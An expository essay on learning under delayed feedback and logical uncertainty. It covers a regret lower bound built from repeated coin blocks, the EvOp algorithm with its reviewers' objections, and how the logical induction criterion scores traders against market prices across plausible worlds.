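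This simplifies the paper's argument, which follows individual runs. A forecaster falls far behind "always heads" if its average prediction for a coin is at most 0.5 and the coin lands heads, and far behind "always tails" if the average is at least 0.5 and the coin lands tails. To avoid both, it would have to lean towards the true result on every coin, and with fair coins it is certain to fail infinitely often. The paper puts the gap at 15 percent or more of all possible loss, which is correct for the constant 0.5 forecaster. But a forecaster that guessed every earlier coin correctly may have lost nothing before the latest block, and then the gap guaranteed in a single run is only 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.125. The argument from expected losses gives 0.15 for every forecaster.

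Suppose the first four coins land heads, tails, tails and heads. After 111 rounds, "always tails" has lost 1, the constant 0.5 expert 27.75 and "always heads" 110. If an exponential-weights learner with Chernov's shrinking learning rate knows all these losses, it begins round 112 with about 99.5 percent of its weight on "always tails" and gives the fourth coin a 0.25 percent chance of landing heads. The coin is fair, so the learner's expected loss in that round is about 0.50, twice the minimum. After the coin lands heads, the totals at round 1,111 are 1,001 for "always tails" and 110 for "always heads", which now has the lowest loss.

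A useful list of experts can hardly leave out the gamblers, because an expert who always predicts 1 is the best there is on a series of questions whose answers are all "yes". Regret also stays large if only one of the two gamblers is dropped. Suppose that "always heads" and the constant 0.5 expert remain. The best expert's loss is then below $T_k/10$ when the latest coin landed heads and at most $T_k/4$ otherwise, which averages to less than $0.175\,T_k$. Every forecaster still has expected regret of at least 0.075 per round.

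The argument doesn't depend on squared error either. Under logarithmic loss, a forecaster who gives the true result probability q loses −ln q. "Always heads" then has an infinite loss after the first tails, so we replace the original pair with two gamblers, one who always gives heads probability 0.9 and one who always gives it 0.1. The one who was right about the latest coin has lost at most 0.33 per round, while every forecaster has an expected loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69, per round.

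### Too few independent outcomes

The first $T$ rounds of this game contain only about $\log_{10} T$ independent outcomes. After 1.1 billion rounds, the forecasters have faced ten coins, and the tenth coin accounts for nine tenths of each forecaster's score.

With 1,111 separate tosses instead of four coins, a gambler would have to be right more than three quarters of the time to beat the constant 0.5 expert. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that either gambler does this is below $10^{-60}$, whereas in the repeated-coin environment one of them always beats the expert.

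Some luck enters any comparison made in hindsight. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives an example with K options, each of which loses 0 or 1 in every round on the toss of a fair coin. No option is better than another, and every learner has an expected loss of T/2. But the option that turns out best has an expected loss of only about

$$\frac{T}{2} - \sqrt{\frac{T \ln K}{2}},$$

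so the learner has positive expected regret without having made any mistake. For ten options and 10,000 rounds, the regret is about 107, or 0.011 per round, and it falls towards zero per round as T grows. With the repeated coins, it stays near 0.20 per round at the end of every block.

The difference is whether the data points are independent. Seldin warns that when they depend on one another, the average error on the data may converge more slowly to the expected error, or not at all. He also compares learning to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. If there are many poor archers, one will probably hit the bull's-eye by accident and be chosen. In the repeated-coin environment, a learner who ranks experts by total loss has the same problem after every block, because a single toss determines almost the whole ranking.

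*No Weighted-Regret Learning in Adversarial Bandits with Delays* (Bistritz, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar block to prove a lower bound. Towards the end of the game, no more feedback arrives and the same losses repeat in every round. The learner's regret over that block can be proportional to its length. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor in effect join infinitely many such blocks, each about nine times as long as everything before it, so no forecaster can recover by continuing to play.

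### Giving later rounds less weight

An obvious way to stop each block from outweighing all the earlier ones is to give later rounds less weight. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor consider a learner that gives round n the weight 1/(10n). The sum of 1/n from some number to ten times that number is about ln 10, so every block after the first few has a total weight of about (ln 10)/10, or 0.23. Each coin then counts about equally. A gambler no longer takes the lead just by being right about the latest coin, and its successes and failures balance out over many coins.

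The repair fails in a second environment from the same paper, where the k-th coin's block has $10^{10^k}$ rounds, so the first three blocks have $10^{10}$, $10^{100}$ and $10^{1000}$ rounds. If round n has weight 1/n (the constant factor of 10 makes no difference), these blocks have total weights of about 24, 207 and 2,072. The latest block therefore again has about nine tenths of the total weight so far, and expected regret per unit of weight again stays near 0.15 or higher.

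Weights of 1/(n ln n) would restore the balance here, but longer blocks would upset it again. The construction works against any fixed weights whose sum is infinite, because each block can be made long enough to have at least nine times the weight of all the earlier blocks together. The gambler who was right about the latest coin then has a weighted loss of at most a tenth of the total weight, while every forecaster has an expected loss of at least a quarter of it. Weights with a finite sum would rule out such blocks, but they would also make late predictions irrelevant. As Bistritz and colleagues point out, a learner could then discard all feedback from the second half of the game without affecting its weighted regret in the limit.

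Weights can still work if they suit the delays. Bistritz and colleagues get their result for delays that grow like t log t by using weights of 1/(t log(t + 1) log log(t + 1)). In the original repeated-coin environment, the first prediction in a block waits about nine times as long as the game has lasted so far, so the delays still grow in proportion to t. In the second environment, the first prediction in a block waits about $t^{10}$, which their method doesn't cover.

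Matching the weights to the delays requires some idea of how fast the delays grow. A reasoner who learns from proofs cannot always know this, because a computable limit on the wait for a proof of "program p halts" would solve the halting problem. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor regard a learning rate tailored to each environment as "tantamount to hardcoding the optimal forecaster in from the beginning".

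### Counting each coin once

Someone who knows which rounds belong to the same coin can divide the losses in each block by the block's length instead of adjusting a learning rate. Every coin then counts once, so the gamblers have to win many separate bets to get ahead. After 40 coins, the chance that either gambler is ahead of the constant 0.5 expert is about 0.07 percent.

It is often hard to tell which mathematical questions share an answer, because sentences that look unrelated can be equivalent, and proving this may take a long proof. For example, number theorists have found many statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. A forecaster who gave each statement a probability before the equivalence was known would in effect have predicted the same coin flip many times. To weight these predictions correctly on the day they are made, the learner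 would need to know equivalences that the deductive process may not output until much later.

Correlations can also be partial. Suppose that 1,000 answers each agree with one hidden coin with probability 0.9, independently of one another given the coin. Any two answers have a correlation of 0.64, and the average of all 1,000 varies as much as the average of about 1.6 independent answers. The learner can't simply divide by 1,000, because the right weight depends on the 0.9, which it would have to estimate from other batches that may have a different structure. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor instead compare experts only on predictions that were each made after the previous one's answer arrived, which doesn't require a list of correlations.

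### Comparing expected losses

Another response is to keep the weights and change the comparison. Write $L$ for the learner's total loss and $L_i$ for that of expert i. Expected regret picks the best expert after the coins have landed and then averages over the possible results. *Pseudo-regret* averages first and then picks the expert with the lowest expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = \mathbb{E}[L] - \mathbb{E}\left[\min_i L_i\right], \qquad \bar{R}_T = \mathbb{E}[L] - \min_i \mathbb{E}[L_i].$$

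In *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) prefer pseudo-regret for problems with random rewards because they find it more natural to compete with the option that is best in expectation than with the one that happened to do best. Pseudo-regret is never larger than expected regret. In the bandit problems they survey, pseudo-regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds, while expected regret generally grows on the order of the square root of that number because of random fluctuations.

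In the repeated-coin environment, the difference is much larger. The constant 0.5 expert has the lowest expected loss, T/4, while each gambler has an expected loss of T/2. The constant 0.5 expert therefore has zero pseudo-regret at every T, although its expected regret at the end of each block is about 0.20T. Each gambler has a pseudo-regret of T/4. Pseudo-regret ranks the experts correctly and does not depend on luck.

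But a learner has to estimate expected losses from outcomes, and if it does so by adding up losses over all rounds, the gamblers mislead it as before.

Mathematical facts pose a deeper problem because they aren't random. The $10^n$-th digit of pi, for example, is fixed. The expected value of a fixed number is the number itself, and Seldin notes that expected regret and pseudo-regret coincide when the losses are deterministic. Suppose that "heads, tails, tails, heads" were four facts of arithmetic. After 1,111 rounds, the constant 0.5 expert would have a regret of 277.75 − 110 = 167.75 by either measure. It would also no longer be the best possible forecaster, since a program with the four answers written into it would have zero loss.

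Saying that 0.5 is nevertheless the right probability requires a theory of what a reasoner should believe about facts it cannot yet compute. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor leave this question open and prove their results for random outcomes. To apply the results to fixed outcomes, they turn to *algorithmic randomness*, which studies when a fixed sequence counts as random. Under Martin-Löf's definition, a sequence is random if it has every computably verifiable property that a randomly generated sequence has with probability 1. The digits of pi are not random in this sense, because a program can compute them and check that the sequence matches its output. A useful definition would allow only tests that a fast program can run, and Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor did not know of a satisfactory one.

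### Correlated parts of a simulation

They expect the gamblers' problem to occur with deterministic computations too. Their example is a learner that predicts larger and larger physics simulations, in which chaotic subsystems take the place of the coins. Suppose one simulation contains 1,000 copies of a chaotic component, all with the same starting state, and the learner has to predict whether each copy ends up on the left or the right. All the copies end up on the same side, but nobody can tell which side without running the simulation. An expert who confidently predicts "left" for every copy is therefore right 1,000 times or wrong 1,000 times. If the next simulation contains 10,000 copies of a different component, that one component's outcome can reverse the ranking of the experts.

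This example is a plausibility argument, because "nobody can tell" has no precise meaning without a definition of randomness for limited reasoners. But a version of the impossibility result holds without randomness. For any deterministic forecaster, we can choose the outcomes block by block, making a block's outcome heads if the forecaster's average prediction in that block is at most 0.5, and tails otherwise. Because squared error is convex, the forecaster loses at least 1/4 per round on average in every block. At the end of each block, one gambler's total loss is still less than a tenth of the number of rounds so far, so the forecaster's regret is at least 0.15 per round.

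If the forecaster is a computer program, another program can simulate it and compute these outcomes. Each outcome is then a mathematical fact with a proof, though the proof may be long. So no computable forecaster is consistent in every environment of this kind, even if each question eventually gets an answer. However, the sequence of outcomes is designed to defeat one particular forecaster, and a different forecaster with enough computing time could predict it perfectly.

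## Can a learner find good experts by scoring only predictions whose answers are in?

In the repeated-coin environment, a gambler can take the lead because a single toss decides thousands of its predictions. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor respond by counting only one of those predictions. Their algorithm, EvOp (short for "eventually optimal predictor"), scores a series of predictions in which each comes after the answer to the one before. They call such a series an *independent subsequence*.

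No forecaster can guarantee low regret in that environment, so EvOp is designed instead to eventually make the same predictions as a Bayes-optimal expert, provided that its list of experts contains one.

### How EvOp chooses an expert

The experts form a numbered list, $f_1, f_2, \dots$, which may be infinite. An expert may abstain in some rounds, but at least one expert predicts in every round. In each round, EvOp does the following:

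1. For each pair of experts i and j and each whole number m, it builds a test sequence from the rounds so far. It takes the first round in which both experts predict and their predictions differ by more than 1/m. Once the answer to that round has arrived, it looks for the next such disagreement, and so on.
2. It adds up the differences in loss over the tests that have answers:

$$S(i,j,m) = \sum_{\text{tests}} \left( \ell_i - \ell_j - \frac{\rho\varepsilon}{2m^2} \right).$$

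   Here $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the two experts' losses on the test, ρ measures how strongly the loss function curves, and ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A low score is good for expert i.
3. It finds each expert's worst score against any rival:

$$W(i) = \max_{j,\,m}\; \bigl[\, i - j - m + S(i,j,m) \,\bigr].$$

4. Among the experts that predict in the current round, it copies the one with the lowest W.

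Each pair of experts needs its own test sequence because the two may disagree only rarely, and a sequence shared by all experts could miss every round in which they do.

The terms i, j and m in step 3 let EvOp handle an infinite list of experts. For m = 0 there are no tests, so comparing expert i with expert 1 gives W(i) ≥ i − 1. An expert far down the list therefore starts at a disadvantage, and EvOp only has to examine finitely many experts in any round. A rival needs a larger lead to affect W(i) if it is far down the list or differs only slightly from expert i.

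The printed pseudocode in Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor has two mistakes. It records the round in which an answer arrived instead of the round of the prediction, and it lets a new disagreement replace one whose answer has not yet arrived. With the repeated coins, the experts disagree in every round, so the second mistake would stop almost every test from finishing. The paper's proofs and its definition of an independent subsequence fit the version described here.

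### Ten coins

Suppose the list contains only "always heads", which predicts 1, and "always 0.5". Under squared error, ρ is 2. With ε = 0.5 and m = 3, the correction in step 2 is 2 × 0.5/(2 × 9) = 1/18, or about 0.056. The two predictions differ by 0.5, which is more than 1/3, so the experts disagree in every round. If the answer arrives at the end of each block, EvOp tests the two experts once per coin.

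When a coin lands heads, "always heads" loses 0 and "always 0.5" loses 0.25. When it lands tails, they lose 1 and 0.25. On average, the score of "always heads" against "always 0.5" rises by 0.25 − 0.056, or about 0.19 per test. In the opposite comparison, the score of "always 0.5" falls by 0.25 + 0.056, or about 0.31. Here are the running scores for ten tosses:

| Coin | Result | "Always heads" against "always 0.5" | "Always 0.5" against "always heads" |
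|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | −0.31 | 0.19 |
| 2 | Tails | 0.39 | −0.61 |
| 3 | Tails | 1.08 | −1.42 |
| 4 | Heads | 0.78 | −1.22 |
| 5 | Heads | 0.47 | −1.03 |
| 6 | Heads | 0.17 | −0.83 |
| 7 | Tails | 0.86 | −1.64 |
| 8 | Heads | 0.56 | −1.44 |
| 9 | Heads | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| 10 | Tails | 0.94 | −2.06 |

After the ninth coin, the total loss is about 1 million for "always heads" and about 27.8 million for "always 0.5", so a learner that ranks experts by total loss would follow "always heads". That expert is behind on EvOp's scores, although six of the first nine coins landed heads.

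EvOp may still be copying the gambler at this point because of the handicap. If "always heads" is expert 1 and "always 0.5" is expert 2, their worst scores after ten coins are 0 and 1. EvOp switches once the gambler's score in the table exceeds 5 (or slightly more for a larger m). This takes 25 to 30 tests on average, and the 25th coin alone takes up $10^{24}$ rounds.

With the list in the opposite order, EvOp copies "always 0.5" from the start. It would switch to the gambler only if the gambler had a lucky streak on the order of 26 heads in a row. The chance of this is below one in ten million, however long the game lasts.

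### Why waiting makes the tests fair

When EvOp picks a prediction to test, the answers to all earlier tests in that sequence are already in, and the experts have been able to learn from them. The score so far therefore contains no information about the next result that an optimal expert has not already used, so the optimal expert has the lower expected loss on the next test whatever happened before. Under squared error, its expected advantage over a rival is the square of the difference between their predictions, which is more than 1/m². If EvOp scored every round of a block, this argument would fail after the first round, because the first result determines all the others.

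The correction is ε/m² under squared error, so for ε = 0.5 it is less than half of the optimal expert's expected advantage. An expert that keeps disagreeing with the optimal one therefore still has a rising score against it. The correction matters more when the optimal expert is the one under examination. EvOp tests it against infinitely many rivals for an unlimited time, and some of them will have lucky streaks. With the correction, the lead that a rival needs grows with the number of tests. The proof bounds the probability that the optimal expert's score against a given rival ever reaches λ by

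$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} e^{-b\left(\lambda + t\rho\varepsilon/(2m^2)\right)} = \frac{e^{-b\lambda}}{1 - e^{-b\rho\varepsilon/(2m^2)}},$$

where t is the number of tests and b is a constant that depends on the loss function. Without the correction, every term would equal $e^{-b\lambda}$ and the sum would be infinite. The proof then adds up such bounds over all rivals j and all values of m. In print it replaces m by 1 in the denominator, which makes the bound too small for larger m. The conclusion survives, because the score includes −m and the resulting factor $e^{-bm}$ shrinks faster than m² grows.

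Reviewers found other gaps. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was evaluating the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where the three authors worked, and asked three anonymous experts to assess the paper. One of them, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), pointed out that the number of tests is random. Learning that a further test takes place might reveal something about its result, which would make the test unfair. The reviewer suspected that considerable effort could fix the proof. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that the proof was "a bit lax" and cited clarifications by Taylor, which the authors added to the paper.

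Waiting also prevents the bias in scores that arises when a learner watches programs run and can only see the answer "halts". EvOp commits to a question before it is clear whether an answer will come. If it picks a program that runs forever, the comparison between the two experts stops permanently and they keep the scores they had.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The main theorem concerns an expert that is Bayes-optimal wherever it predicts, and that predicts only on questions which, with probability 1, eventually get an answer. If the list contains such an expert f, and f predicts on a subsequence $s_1, s_2, \dots$ of the rounds, then with probability 1

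$$\bigl|\, \ell(\text{EvOp}, s_n) - \ell(f, s_n) \,\bigr| \to 0,$$

where $\ell(\cdot, s_n)$ is the loss in round $s_n$.

The proof combines the handicap with the fair tests. With probability 1, the worst score of f stays below some bound B. Since W(i) is at least i − 1, only finitely many experts can score below B. Those that keep disagreeing with f by more than a fixed amount have worst scores that go to infinity, so EvOp drops them. The others either stop predicting in the same rounds as f or come to agree with it. So on the rounds where f predicts, EvOp eventually copies only experts whose predictions converge to those of f.

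The theorem covers a version of the paper's motivating case in which random draws replace the digits of pi. The string alternates between halting bits and draws that each have a 10 percent chance of being a 7. An expert that gives 10 percent on the draws and abstains on the halting bits is Bayes-optimal wherever it predicts, so EvOp's predictions on the draws converge to 10 percent, whatever the other experts do on the halting bits.

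Consistency only requires average regret to vanish, while the theorem shows that the difference in loss on individual predictions vanishes. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the theorem compares EvOp with an optimal expert. With the repeated coins, EvOp ends up predicting 0.5 and, like every forecaster, keeps falling behind one gambler or the other in total loss. The second external reviewer for Open Philanthropy doubted the impossibility result, believing that the optimal forecaster's regret vanishes in expectation. That is true of pseudo-regret, but the paper uses expected regret.

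A second theorem bounds the time that EvOp needs to settle on the optimal expert, for a finite list of experts who predict in every round and never stop disagreeing. Let g(t) be a time by which the answer to question t has arrived, and let h(t) be a time by which the optimal expert and any given rival have disagreed again after round t. A test that begins in round t is over by g(t), and the next one begins by h(g(t)), so the time for k tests is bounded by applying g and then h, k times. EvOp needs a number of tests proportional to log(1/p) to have settled on the optimal expert with probability at least 1 − p. Reducing the risk of failure from 1 percent to 0.01 percent therefore roughly doubles the number of tests, but it can much more than double the time they take.

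If every answer arrives 100 rounds late and the experts always disagree, 26 tests take about 2,600 rounds. If the answer to question t arrives at time 2t instead, the same tests take on the order of 100 million rounds. If question n is about the $10^n$-th digit of pi and its answer arrives on day $10^n$, the first test runs from day 1 to day 10, the second runs from day 11 to day $10^{11}$, and the third ends on a day whose number has about 100 billion digits. By day $10^{11}$, eleven digits have been proved, but EvOp has used only two of them. As far as anyone knows, the other nine would have been just as informative. EvOp leaves them out because it has no way to distinguish unrelated answers from eleven copies of the same coin flip.

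Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor write that calling these bounds "weak" is an understatement. If the questions are about arbitrary programs, some never get an answer, so g is infinite and the second theorem doesn't apply.

### Imperfect experts, related sentences and fixed facts

The first theorem doesn't apply if the list has no optimal expert, and EvOp may then choose badly. Suppose every outcome is heads, and the answers to each batch of 1,000 questions arrive together at the end of the batch. Expert A predicts 1 on the first question of each batch and 0 on the other 999. Expert B always predicts 0.5. EvOp tests the pair on the first question of each batch, because that is their first disagreement after the previous answers came in. Expert A wins every test, so EvOp comes to copy it and loses 999 per batch, while expert B loses 250. An optimal expert can't be passed over like this, because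 no rival has a lower expected loss on any question, tested or untested. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor leave the problem of matching the best imperfect expert to future research.

The assumption of an optimal expert is therefore a strong one. An internal reviewer for Open Philanthropy objected that it more or less assumes the conclusion, because if some predictor is optimal on both short and long computations, a learner that does well on the short ones will also do well on the long ones. The first external reviewer found it nearly self-defeating to answer a question about limited computing power with infinitely many experts and unlimited computation. The same reviewer saw a dilemma. If all the questions are of one kind, an ordinary learner eventually gets enough answers, and if they are of several kinds, the learner needs a description of each question to tell them apart.

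Soares replied that the learner is meant to face all computations at once and find the predictable ones. He pictures a search that runs every program in turn and reports each result as it occurs, with the program's number, running time and output, which gives the learner data to learn from. The reply answers the second half of the dilemma better than the first. On the first half, the repeated coins are questions of a single kind, and an ordinary learner fails on them even though every answer arrives, so having many answers is not enough by itself.

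EvOp also has no mechanism for making its probabilities consistent with each other. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor give the example of two claims, "this computation halts and outputs 1" and "this computation does not halt, or outputs something else". A good reasoner's probabilities for the two should add up to about 1. But EvOp may copy one expert on the first claim and a different expert on the second, and it never compares the two answers.

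Finally, both theorems are about random outcomes, while mathematical facts are fixed. The first theorem still holds for fixed sequences that are Martin-Löf random, because the two main steps of its proof describe computable properties that random sequences have with probability 1. One such sequence is the binary expansion of Chaitin's Ω, a number that encodes how many programs halt. But no computable expert can do better on it than by predicting 0.5 every time, so EvOp has nothing to learn.

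Applying the argument to the digits of pi would require a definition of randomness relative to fast experts, which is missing. If a fast expert kept beating the optimal expert on a sequence, it would have found a pattern in the sequence, so the sequence would not be random relative to fast experts. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor consider this a strong reason to expect their result to hold under such a definition.

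### One of two subproblems

In April 2016 MIRI announced the paper in *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, together with *Inductive Coherence* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benya Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Soares. The announcement lists two things a reasoner should be able to do with claims it cannot yet prove or refute. First, it should notice how often similar claims turn out to be true, and so assign a probability of about 10 percent to a distant digit of pi being a 7. EvOp was the proposed solution to this subproblem. Second, it should notice logical relations between claims. For example, its probabilities for the claims that a program outputs an odd number and that the same program outputs an even number should add up to at most 1, even before anyone has run the program.

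*Inductive Coherence* deals with the second ability. Earlier work had asked for *coherence*, which requires probabilities to obey the laws of logic and probability, but only in the limit of unlimited thinking time. A reasoner could meet this requirement and still give both claims about the program a probability of 1 until it ran the program. *Inductive Coherence* adds a requirement that applies before the limit is reached. If a polynomial-time program can identify a pattern in what is provable, the reasoner must recognize and use the pattern "not much later" than that program. The paper modifies an earlier algorithm by Demski and shows that the modified version meets this requirement. For instance, in a long series of pairs of mutually exclusive sentences, the algorithm's probabilities eventually reflect the exclusions, including those it has not yet proved.

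Neither solution helped with the other subproblem, and MIRI reported that the two looked hard to reconcile. Soares later said that neither paper was particularly compelling on its own, and that he was interested in how badly their simple methods fitted together. Before the reviews came in, he had given the EvOp paper an 8 percent chance of being rated "good" by an external reviewer. By September 2016, attempts to combine the two approaches had led to logical induction, in which a single criterion implies both abilities. Garrabrant and colleagues list the two April papers among the earlier attempts to make those abilities precise.

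## How does a logical inductor keep score before anything is proved?

EvOp's scores change only when an answer arrives. The logical induction criterion removes this dependence by scoring bets against a reasoner's probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues treat those probabilities as prices at which the reasoner must buy and sell. They value every bet from the day someone makes it, with a separate value for each way the open questions could still turn out.

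The idea is a weaker version of the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person will accept but will lose money on whatever happens. Ramsey and de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them is open to one. This standard is too strict for mathematics, because only a logically omniscient reasoner could meet it. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) repeat the philosopher Ellery Eells's objection that a bookie only has to know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. If the bookie has a proof of A and the reasoner sells shares of A at 30 cents, the bookie is certain to gain 70 cents per share. The new criterion allows losses like this one and only requires, as Yuan puts it, that no efficient bookie can win arbitrarily large amounts without taking on arbitrarily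 large risks.

### Markets and traders

A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists $P_1, P_2, \dots$, where $P_n(A)$ is the price of sentence A on day n, a rational number between 0 and 1. A share of A pays 1 dollar if A is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30 percent corresponds to a price of 30 cents. The reasoner must buy or sell any number of shares at the listed price. Someone who sells a share without owning one receives the price now and owes a dollar if the sentence is true.

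A *trading strategy* for day n lists some sentences and the number of shares to buy of each, with negative numbers for sales. The strategy calculates these numbers from fixed rational numbers and any prices up to and including day n by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing by numbers that are at least 1. A *trader* is a sequence of such strategies, one for each day. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The program can refer to a price without computing it, so a fast trader can respond to prices that took the reasoner much longer to compute.

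In one of the paper's examples, a trader compares the prices of A and "not not A", which mean the same thing. It buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, and the number of shares of each equals the price difference in dollars. If A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 45 cents, the trader buys 0.05 shares of A and sells 0.05 shares of "not not A". The two payouts cancel whether A is true or false, so the trader keeps a quarter of a cent. If the gap stays open and the trader repeats this every day, it makes a dollar every 400 days.

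### Why trades must vary continuously with prices

A strategy may use only continuous calculations, so a small change in a price leads to a small change in the number of shares traded. Without this restriction, any market could be exploited, because a sentence can refer to its own price. Let X be a sentence that is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. Suppose a trader buys one share of X if the price is below 50 cents and otherwise sells one. At 49 cents, X is true and the trader gains 51 cents. At 50 cents, X is false and the trader keeps the 50 cents it received. The trader gains at least 50 cents at every price, and it could do the same with a new sentence every day.

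A continuous trader has to switch gradually from buying to selling. For example, it might buy a full share at 49 cents or less, sell a full share at 51 cents or more, and in between buy $(0.50 - p)/0.01$ shares at a price of p dollars. At 49.9 cents it buys a tenth of a share and gains about 5 cents. At 50 cents it doesn't trade, so the reasoner can set that price and lose nothing. X is then false despite its price of 50 cents, but the trader can't profit from the error.

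A continuous strategy that buys a sentence at one price and sells it at another must trade nothing at some price in between. If it buys at every price, the reasoner can charge a full dollar, and no buyer profits at that price. The construction of a logical inductor depends on such prices. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity requirement as limited precision: a trader can see the prices but cannot react to arbitrarily small differences between them. This does little to limit ordinary strategies. A trader who wants to buy A below 30 cents can buy a full share at prices up to 29 cents and gradually reduce the amount to zero between 29 and 30.

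### Plausible worlds and the criterion

A *world* assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything the deductive process has output by day n. A plausible world never makes both A and "not A" true, but it can make "1 + 1 = 2" false until a proof of it appears. A world treats a general claim such as "for every x, prg(x) is 0, 1 or 2" as a single unit, so it can make that claim true and the instance for x = 5 false until the deductive process outputs something that connects them.

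These worlds count because a reasoner with limited time can't recognize all the contradictions in them. New proofs remove worlds and never add any. A computer can value a portfolio by checking finitely many combinations of true and false against the sentences proved so far, although the number of combinations can double with each additional sentence.

Write $T_i(A)$ for the number of shares of A that the trader buys on day i, and let $W(A)$ be 1 if A is true in world W and 0 if it is false. The value of the trader's holdings on day n in world W, including the cash it has paid and received, is

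$$V_n(W) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{A} T_i(A)\,\bigl( W(A) - P_i(A) \bigr).$$

The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over every day n and every world that is plausible on that day, are bounded below but not above. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

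Suppose that a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, that the sentence's proof appears on day 10, and that a trader buys one share every day. On day 9 the trader holds nine shares and is down 4.50 dollars in worlds where the sentence is false. On day 10 the proof rules out those worlds. The trader's ten shares then show a profit of 5 dollars in every plausible world, and the profit grows by 50 cents each day after that. The trader's loss never exceeds 4.50 dollars in any plausible world and its profit has no upper limit, so it exploits the market.

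The lower bound includes the −4.50 from day 9 even though later proofs exclude the worlds in which the trader had lost that much. A bet on a theorem is therefore risky until the theorem is proved. The upper side of the definition is more lenient. For any given limit, the trader's gains only have to exceed it in some plausible world on some day.

### When the proof comes late

Suppose a trader buys one share of A for 30 cents on day 3, and A is not settled until day 1,000. A learner that ranks experts by recorded loss has nothing to record for 997 days. But the trade has two possible outcomes from the start, a gain of 70 cents in worlds where A is true and a loss of 30 cents in worlds where it is false. A proof or refutation on day 1,000 rules out one of them. A delay of a million days would leave both outcomes possible for longer, but the amounts would be the same.

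The trader also doesn't have to wait for the proof. If the price of A rises to 50 cents on day 20, it can sell the share. It has then paid 30 cents, received 50 and holds nothing, so it has gained 20 cents in every world. If the price kept moving between 30 and 50 cents forever, a trader could keep repeating this and gain without limit, which is why the prices of a logical inductor have to converge.

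This kind of profit depends on the reasoner's later price, not on whether A is true, so the trader gains its 20 cents even if A is false and 30 cents was the better price. The reasoner loses the money because it changed its price in a way the trader could exploit.

### When a proof settles only a combination

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate partial feedback with two sentences, A and B, where the theory proves "A or B" but proves neither sentence on its own. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents each and 10 shares of B at 30 cents each, for 5 dollars in total.

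| Case | Payout in dollars | Value after subtracting the 5 dollars paid |
|---|---|---|
| Only A true | 10 | +5 |
| Only B true | 10 | +5 |
| Both true | 20 | +15 |
| Neither true | 0 | −5 |

Once "A or B" is proved, no plausible world makes both A and B false, so the portfolio shows a profit of at least 5 dollars in every remaining plausible world. This is true even if the deductive process never settles A or B individually and no share ever pays out. If the prices stay the same, the trader can buy the same portfolio every day and exploit the market. To prevent this, the reasoner has to raise its probabilities for A and B until they add up to about 1 or more.

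Sometimes a trader can profit without a proof. An early draft by Garrabrant and colleagues describes a market where a sentence and its negation each cost 40 cents. A trader who buys one share of each pays 80 cents and is owed a dollar. Under the final definition, exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the trader gains 20 cents a day, starting on the first day.

However, the proof of "A or B" doesn't determine how the reasoner should divide its probability between A and B. Suppose again that each day brings a new pair with no other proof about it. If the reasoner always gives the first sentence 0.1 and the second 0.9, and only the first is ever true, its regret is large. But a trader who buys the first sentence at 10 cents every day doesn't exploit the reasoner, because after n days the trader is down 0.10n dollars in the worlds where every purchase fails, and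 those worlds remain plausible. The criterion therefore doesn't count the part of the reasoner's error that no proof could reveal.

### When no proof ever comes

Suppose a share of an undecidable sentence U costs 30 cents every day, and a trader buys one share daily. U is always true in some plausible worlds and false in others. The table compares this trader, in dollars, with one who buys shares on the same terms in a sentence that the theory proves on day 1,000.

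| Day | Highest value, never settled | Lowest value, never settled | Lowest value, proved on day 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 10 | +7.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| 999 | +699.30 | −299.70 | −299.70 |
| 1,000 | +700 | −300 | +700 |
| 10,000 | +7,000 | −3,000 | +7,000 |

The trader in U has unlimited possible gains but also unlimited possible losses, so it doesn't exploit the market. A trader who sells a share of U every day doesn't exploit it either, because its lowest possible value falls by 70 cents a day. The other buyer does exploit the market, because its values never go below −299.70.

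For the first 999 days the two buyers have identical ledgers, and no general method could determine which of them will see a proof. The criterion doesn't require anyone to know, because exploitation depends on the whole infinite history. An unanswered question therefore never has to count as a loss or drop out of the score.

The buyer of U fails even if U is true, as the general claim about prg is. The criterion still rules out some prices for such sentences. For example, if the price of U fell towards zero, a trader could buy more and more shares for a limited total sum.

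### Unsettled bets tie up capital

The lower bound on a trader's values works like starting capital. A trader that starts with b dollars has $b + V_n(W)$ dollars in world W on day n. Its values are bounded below exactly when some finite b would keep it out of debt in every plausible world on every day.

With 3 dollars, for example, a trader can buy one share in each of ten unsettled sentences at 30 cents a share. If all ten sentences are false in some plausible world, the trader has nothing left there and can't take on more risk in that world. It can bet again if a proof rules out that world or if it sells some of its shares. The risk depends on which worlds are still plausible, not on the trader's confidence or reasons, so even a share in a theorem ties up its full price until the theorem is proved.

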